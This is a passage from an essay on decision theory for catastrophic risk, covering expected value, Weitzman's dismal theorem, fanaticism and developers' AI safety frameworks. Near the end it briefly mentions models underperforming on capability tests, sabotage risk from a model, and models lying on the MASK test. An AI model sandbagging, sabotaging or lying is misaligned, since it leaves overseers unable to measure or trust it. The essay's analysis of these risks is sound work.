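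A backstop would also need to define precisely the event it covers. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

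## Whether the fault lies in expected value or in how it is calculated

Most of the errors described so far come from incomplete calculations. An analyst who relies on ten years of records, or counts only the company's own losses, leaves out terms that belong in the sum. Defenders of expected value conclude that organisations should complete the calculation, not replace it. Critics think that even a complete calculation fails for some losses, because the result is infinite, does not reflect the danger of ruin, or depends entirely on one remote possibility.

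### The case for a complete calculation

A complete expected-value calculation covers every possible outcome and everyone affected. The company in the first example put its expected loss at $10,000 a year. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $500 million failure adds $50,000, and the uncompensated harm to customers and bystanders adds $40,000. The full figure is $100,000, ten times the company's estimate, though both use the same rule. Small losses to millions of people and the extra losses from failures that happen together can be added in the same way.

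An average in dollars still counts one ruinous loss the same as many small losses with the same total. Expected utility instead averages how much each outcome matters to the person or company affected. A common choice is to measure this by the logarithm of wealth, which makes each dollar matter more as money runs out. A company with $1.1 million in assets would then pay up to about $26,000 a year to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1 million, while a company with $100 million would pay up to about $10,050.

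John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms will act as if maximising expected utility. The most disputed axiom is independence, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin flip between A and C to one between B and C, whatever C is.

In *A Small Chance of Disaster* (2013), the philosopher John Broome accepts that there are real reasons to doubt expected value theory but thinks it is nearer the truth than the alternatives. He points out that, under the theory, people should already worry about unlikely disasters. A house fire is improbable, but a fire extinguisher may still be worth buying. On this view, an organisation that plans only for the most likely outcome is misapplying the theory.

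### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument that a complete calculation can break down comes from the economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. His example was global warming, but the mathematics applies to any danger with no known limit whose scale people have to learn from limited evidence. It has four steps:

1. Let *C* be what people will have to live on in the future, with today's level set at 1. An extra unit is worth *C*^−*η*, where *η* measures aversion to risk. If *η* is 2, the unit is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption.
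2. The logarithm of *C* equals a known average plus *s* × *Z*. Here *Z* is a random shock that might follow a bell curve, and *s* is the scale of the shocks, which nobody knows.
3. An analyst estimates *s* from *n* observations and some prior knowledge, whose strength is *k*. Very large values of *s* become unlikely but never impossible. Averaging over all of them turns the bell curve into a heavy-tailed one, whose height falls roughly as 1 ÷ |ln *C*|^(*n* + *k*).
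4. To find the expected value of an extra unit, the analyst multiplies its value at each level of consumption by the probability of that level and adds up the results. As ln *C* falls, the value rises exponentially but the probability shrinks only as a power, so the total is infinite.

For example, suppose *n* + *k* is 20 and *η* is 2. As ln *C* goes from −50 to −100, the probability density falls by a factor of about a million, but an extra unit becomes about 10⁴³ times as valuable. More observations delay this effect but don't prevent it. Taken literally, the result means society should give up almost anything today for one guaranteed unit in the future.

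Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally, and removes it by setting a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce a small risk of death or of civilisation's collapse. If they value survival at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. An extra unit of consumption at these floors is worth 10,000 and a million times as much as one today, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching the floor adds 10 and 1,000 to the expected value, respectively. Weitzman's lasting point is that the answer is finite but depends on a number nobody knows well, much as the mean of a heavy-tailed loss depends on its cap.

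### Nordhaus's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem's conditions don't hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) concentrates on two of those conditions.

One assumption is that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under Weitzman's original assumption, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 10^−1,000,000. Broome also rejects the idea that a catastrophe could be infinitely bad, arguing that humans are a finite species on a finite planet. The numerical example above supports Nordhaus and Broome, since at ln *C* = −50 the whole world would be living on far less than one cent.

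The theorem also applies only if the tail is heavy enough. Nordhaus tested this using falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He calculates that with an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is higher than economists normally observe.

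The margin is narrower than this suggests. With an exponent of 3, expected utility becomes infinitely bad when *η* reaches 4, but Weitzman's theorem is about the expected value of an extra unit, which becomes infinite when *η* reaches 3. With the exponent of 2.4 for the worst disasters, that limit falls to 2.4, not far above the value of 2 that Weitzman considers plausible. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and a record of national disasters can't show how heavy the tail would be for global disasters.

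Nordhaus's most useful objection for a decision-maker is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they wouldn't affect which asteroid defence to buy. Likewise, a company choosing between two ways to monitor an AI system needs to know how much harm each would prevent, even if the total expected harm is impossible to calculate.

Nordhaus concludes that nobody has yet found a clear case where the theorem applies, but that analysts should stay alert for one. His other candidates include asteroids, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement".

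### The St Petersburg game

Infinite expectations troubled mathematicians long before Weitzman. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the problem to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes *n* flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. Yet Chen and Wang say few people would pay more than $20 to play.

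No real casino could pay every prize. If the largest possible prize is about $1 billion, the game's expected value is only $31. Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738 that players care about the logarithm of their money, in which case someone with no other wealth should value the game at $4.

Chen and Wang explain that the logarithm doesn't solve the problem, because if the prizes grow fast enough, for example as *e* to the power 2ⁿ, the expected logarithm is infinite too. The player should then prefer even a tiny share of the prize to any fixed sum.

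Capping utility prevents this, but extra benefit or harm hardly counts near the cap. If the scale for harm levelled off at around a million deaths, cutting a possible death toll from two billion to one billion would seem almost worthless. The top class in the MIT survey of AI risks had the same problem.

### Bets that compound

Even a finite mean can mislead people whose gains and losses compound over many bets. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, use a coin toss that increases a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, over two rounds, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round.

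After 100 rounds, the mean result of a $1,000 stake is about $131,500 and the median is about $5. Only 14% of gamblers are ahead, and their enormous winnings account for the high mean.

The effect is stronger if a bet can end in ruin. Suppose a company has a 90% chance each year of doubling in value and a 10% chance of going bankrupt. Its expected value grows by 80% a year, but it has only a 12% chance of surviving 20 years.

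Peters and Adamou recommend maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth. They accept averages across many gamblers if the gamblers pool and share their results. This reasoning applies to the 1,000 companies in the earlier example only if their failures are independent.

Economists reply that expected utility never assumed that anyone receives the average. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, argue that it ranks uncertain choices, including choices that a person makes only once. They also show that ranking by growth can go badly wrong. Suppose someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds:

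- **Process A** divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving less than a cent.
- **Process B** multiplies wealth by 10 in almost every round, but each round has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10^200,000. It leaves $10 million with a probability of more than 99.9%.

Process A has the higher average growth rate, but almost everyone would choose B. If a loss could reduce wealth to exactly zero, a strict growth rule would reject even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it, no matter how large the payment for accepting the risk.

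The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Peters and Adamou prove that maximising growth is the same as maximising expected utility if the utility function matches how wealth changes, which for bets that multiply wealth means a logarithmic function. The coin toss is therefore a good argument against ranking compounding risks by expected dollars, but a weak one against expected utility.

### Giving worse outcomes extra weight

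The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a larger change. In her theory, people may reasonably care about how outcomes are spread as well as how good each one is. She sorts the outcomes from worst to best and calculates

risk-weighted value = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

Here *u*₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, *u*₂ that of the next worst, and so on. *p*₂ is the probability of getting outcome 2 or better. The function *r* expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

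In Buchak's example, a student has a 99% chance of success as a lawyer, with a utility of 1, or a 10% chance of success as a musician, with a utility of 10. Failure has a utility of 0 in either career. Music has the higher expected utility, at 1 compared with 0.99 for law. If the probability of success is instead weighted by *r*(*p*) = *p*², law is worth 0.98 and music 0.1.

Squaring the probability is the same as judging a gamble by the average of the worse of two independent tries. For an insurer that covers the 1,000 companies, the expected loss is $10 million whether or not they share a fault. The risk-weighted loss is about $11.8 million if failures are independent and $19.9 million if the companies share a fault. The theory therefore captures a difference that expected loss in dollars misses. But this function roughly doubles the weight of any rare loss, whether it is $1 million or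 $80 billion, so it doesn't treat catastrophes differently from smaller rare losses.

Buchak also argues that people who make decisions for others, without knowing how those others feel about risk, should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This matters for harm to bystanders, who had no say in the risk.

The theory violates the independence axiom, so someone who follows it may sometimes rationally refuse free information, as Buchak showed in earlier work. A safety team that used it might turn down a free test, which is a serious drawback when the main problem is ignorance.

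### When a tiny probability outweighs everything

Some critics worry instead that expected value gives rare disasters too much weight. In Broome's comparison for climate change, the amount of warming that is likely will kill tens of millions of people. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills billions also has an expected toll of tens of millions, so the deaths alone don't make the catastrophe dominate the calculation.

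Extinction would also prevent tens of trillions of people from ever living, by Broome's conservative estimate. If that counts as a loss, it can outweigh every other loss in the calculation. With ten trillion future people, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would count as much as saving 10,000 lives for certain. Broome notes that most people don't think it is bad in itself if extra people never exist, so the calculation depends on an unsettled moral question. It is also easy to abuse, because nobody can check a claim to have reduced a risk by one in a billion.

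Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough benefit is worth pursuing at any odds, however small. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the view because rejecting it has four costs:

- People must refuse some very attractive trades, such as a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger benefit.
- They must rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently, or else let absurdly small differences in probability change their choices.
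- Their rankings can depend on distant events that nobody's choice affects. If extra good matters less when the world already contains a lot of it, someone may need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were.
- They must often refuse to rank two gambles in a way that they already know they would after learning more.

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the first cost in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life and can swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them, the chance of any extra life is below 10⁻²¹. They prove that any theory must imply that such "reckless" gambles are worth taking, that it is sometimes right to pass up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or that A can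 be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can stop using the theory when it gives absurd results. His blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) points out that humans have managed without it for most of their history. This avoids the paradox but gives no rule for when to stop using the theory. Christian Tarsney takes a middle position. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he argues that reasonable people may leave such gambles unranked, so that neither accepting nor refusing them is a mistake.

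A simpler rule is to ignore any probability below a fixed level, such as one in a million. The result then depends on how people divide up the risk. If the provider of the chatbot that injures 100 people a day applied the rule to each conversation, it would ignore those injuries, because each conversation has only a one in ten million chance of causing one.

These puzzles have little to do with most of the AI risks discussed so far. Even if the MIT panel's probabilities of catastrophe are a thousand times too high, the true probabilities are still far above one in a billion.

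### Can anyone estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe?

In July 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can estimate a probability from similar past events, from a theory of how the event would happen, or from judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor found no suitable past events and no adequate theory, so forecasters have only judgement to rely on.

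Some doubt that anyone can test a forecaster's judgement about rare events, because a good record on common events doesn't show skill at rare ones. Suppose a forecaster keeps giving a 1% chance to events whose true probability is one in 10,000. Even if the 1% figure were right, it would take about 300 independent forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event, so the mistake could go unnoticed for decades. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with strong records put it at 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to close the gap.

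Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a stranger's guess is not such a reason. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Many decisions need only a rough bound on the probability of disaster. Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million a year and halves the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The programme is worth buying if the chance without it is above 0.02%, so experts who disagree about whether it is 0.1% or 5% can still agree to buy the tests. Even if a government refuses to use any number, rejecting the programme makes sense only if the chance is below 0.02% or the tests don't work.

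This reply fails when credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. If they range from 0.001% to 1%, the calculation can't show whether the tests are worth buying, and the government has to decide on other grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against expensive or coercive policies than against cheap ones.

### Other rules and their faults

Several rules avoid relying on the mean. None of them is free of judgement or hard to manipulate.

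| Rule | What it needs | What it ignores | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-fatality limit | Probabilities of large accidents | Benefits, and harm other than deaths | Divide one activity into several that each pass |
| Tail average | Losses and probabilities far into the tail | Differences among ordinary years | Pick a convenient share of years, or omit a scenario |
| Minimax regret | Every option and its result in each situation | How likely each situation is | Add or remove an option |
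| Strong precaution | Evidence that serious harm is possible | Harm from the precaution itself | Apply it only to a rival's proposal |

**Frequency-fatality limits** set a maximum annual probability for accidents that kill at least *N* people. The limit for a US Army Corps of Engineers dam is roughly 0.001 ÷ *N*, and a Dutch guideline for chemical plants is 0.001 ÷ *N*².

| Deaths | Corps dams | Dutch chemical plants |
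|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Under the Dutch rule, an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times as rare, which gives extra weight to large disasters. But a limit of this kind can reject the safer of two projects. Suppose one dam has a 1-in-9,000 annual chance of killing exactly ten people and poses no other danger. It averages about 0.0011 deaths a year and fails the Corps's test. A second dam that sits exactly on the limit for every death toll up to 1,000 would pass, even though it averages about 0.0075 deaths a year and could kill 100 times as many people at once. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander criticised the limits for this kind of inconsistency in 1997 and preferred expected utility.

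It is also unclear what the limit would apply to in AI. If 1,000 companies were each allowed a 1-in-100,000 annual risk of an accident that kills 100 people, and the accidents were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 1% a year. A limit on the model provider would cover all the companies together.

**Tail averages**, which the three-risk example compared with other measures, depend on the least certain probabilities, so they don't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

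**Minimax regret** requires no probabilities. Regret is the difference between what a choice earns and what the best choice would have earned in the same situation, and the rule is to make the largest possible regret as small as possible. In this invented example, the payoffs are in millions of dollars:

| Choice | If the model is sound | If the model is faulty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
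| Deploy now | +10 | −90 | 90 |
| Test first | +6 | −2 | 4 |
| Don't deploy | 0 | 0 | 10 |

To minimize its largest regret, the company should test first. Suppose it could instead sell backup services to other users of the model, which would lose $8 million if the model is sound and earn $13 million if it is faulty. The largest regret becomes $15 million for testing, $13 million for not deploying and $18 million for selling backups. The company should now choose not to deploy, so adding an option it doesn't take has changed its decision. A manager who wants a particular answer can exploit this by choosing which options to include.

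**Strong precaution** means taking serious measures whenever nobody can rule out serious harm. Buchak lists the common complaints that it lacks justification, is vague and considers only the worst case. The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it would forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, a hospital might harm patients by deploying a diagnostic model that makes mistakes, or by waiting and missing cancers that the model would have found. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. He accepts a narrower version for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, provided that people weigh the drawbacks of the precautions.

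### The rules that AI developers follow

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring an estimate of expected harm. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have to model how each risk could cause harm and estimate its probability and severity.

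However, the Code lets them express the estimate as a word such as "moderate" or as a risk matrix, with the faults described earlier. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they normally define tiers based on a model's capabilities and add a safety margin. They may include probabilities of harm in the tiers, but the Code sets no numerical limit.

Developers' safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's framework has similar thresholds, called "critical capability levels".

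Developers can test for these thresholds before anyone is hurt. But the thresholds don't measure harm, as Touzet and colleagues objected. Two models with the same hacking score reach the same threshold even if one has 10,000 users and the other a billion. Developers can also fail to notice that a model has reached a threshold, either because they test half-heartedly or because the model does worse in the test than it could.

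OpenAI's framework excludes most diffuse harm by design. It covers a capability only if the harm could be both severe and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2025 revision removed persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to other company policies.

In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced regular risk reports, which combine a model's capabilities, the possible routes to harm and the safeguards into an overall judgement of risk. This judgement is closer to an expected loss than a capability threshold is, but it is expressed in words. A pilot report in 2025 described the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by one of Anthropic's models as very low but not negligible, which one reader could take to mean one in 1,000 and another one in a million.

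xAI did publish numerical limits in August 2025, but for test results instead of harm. One of them required its models to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK, which checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. None of these companies' frameworks states a maximum annual probability of killing a given number of people, as the rules for dams and chemical plants do. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable and then use that limit to set their capability thresholds. A developer would then have to explain why a particular hacking score corresponds to, say, a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a $10 billion loss, and outsiders could challenge the reasoning.
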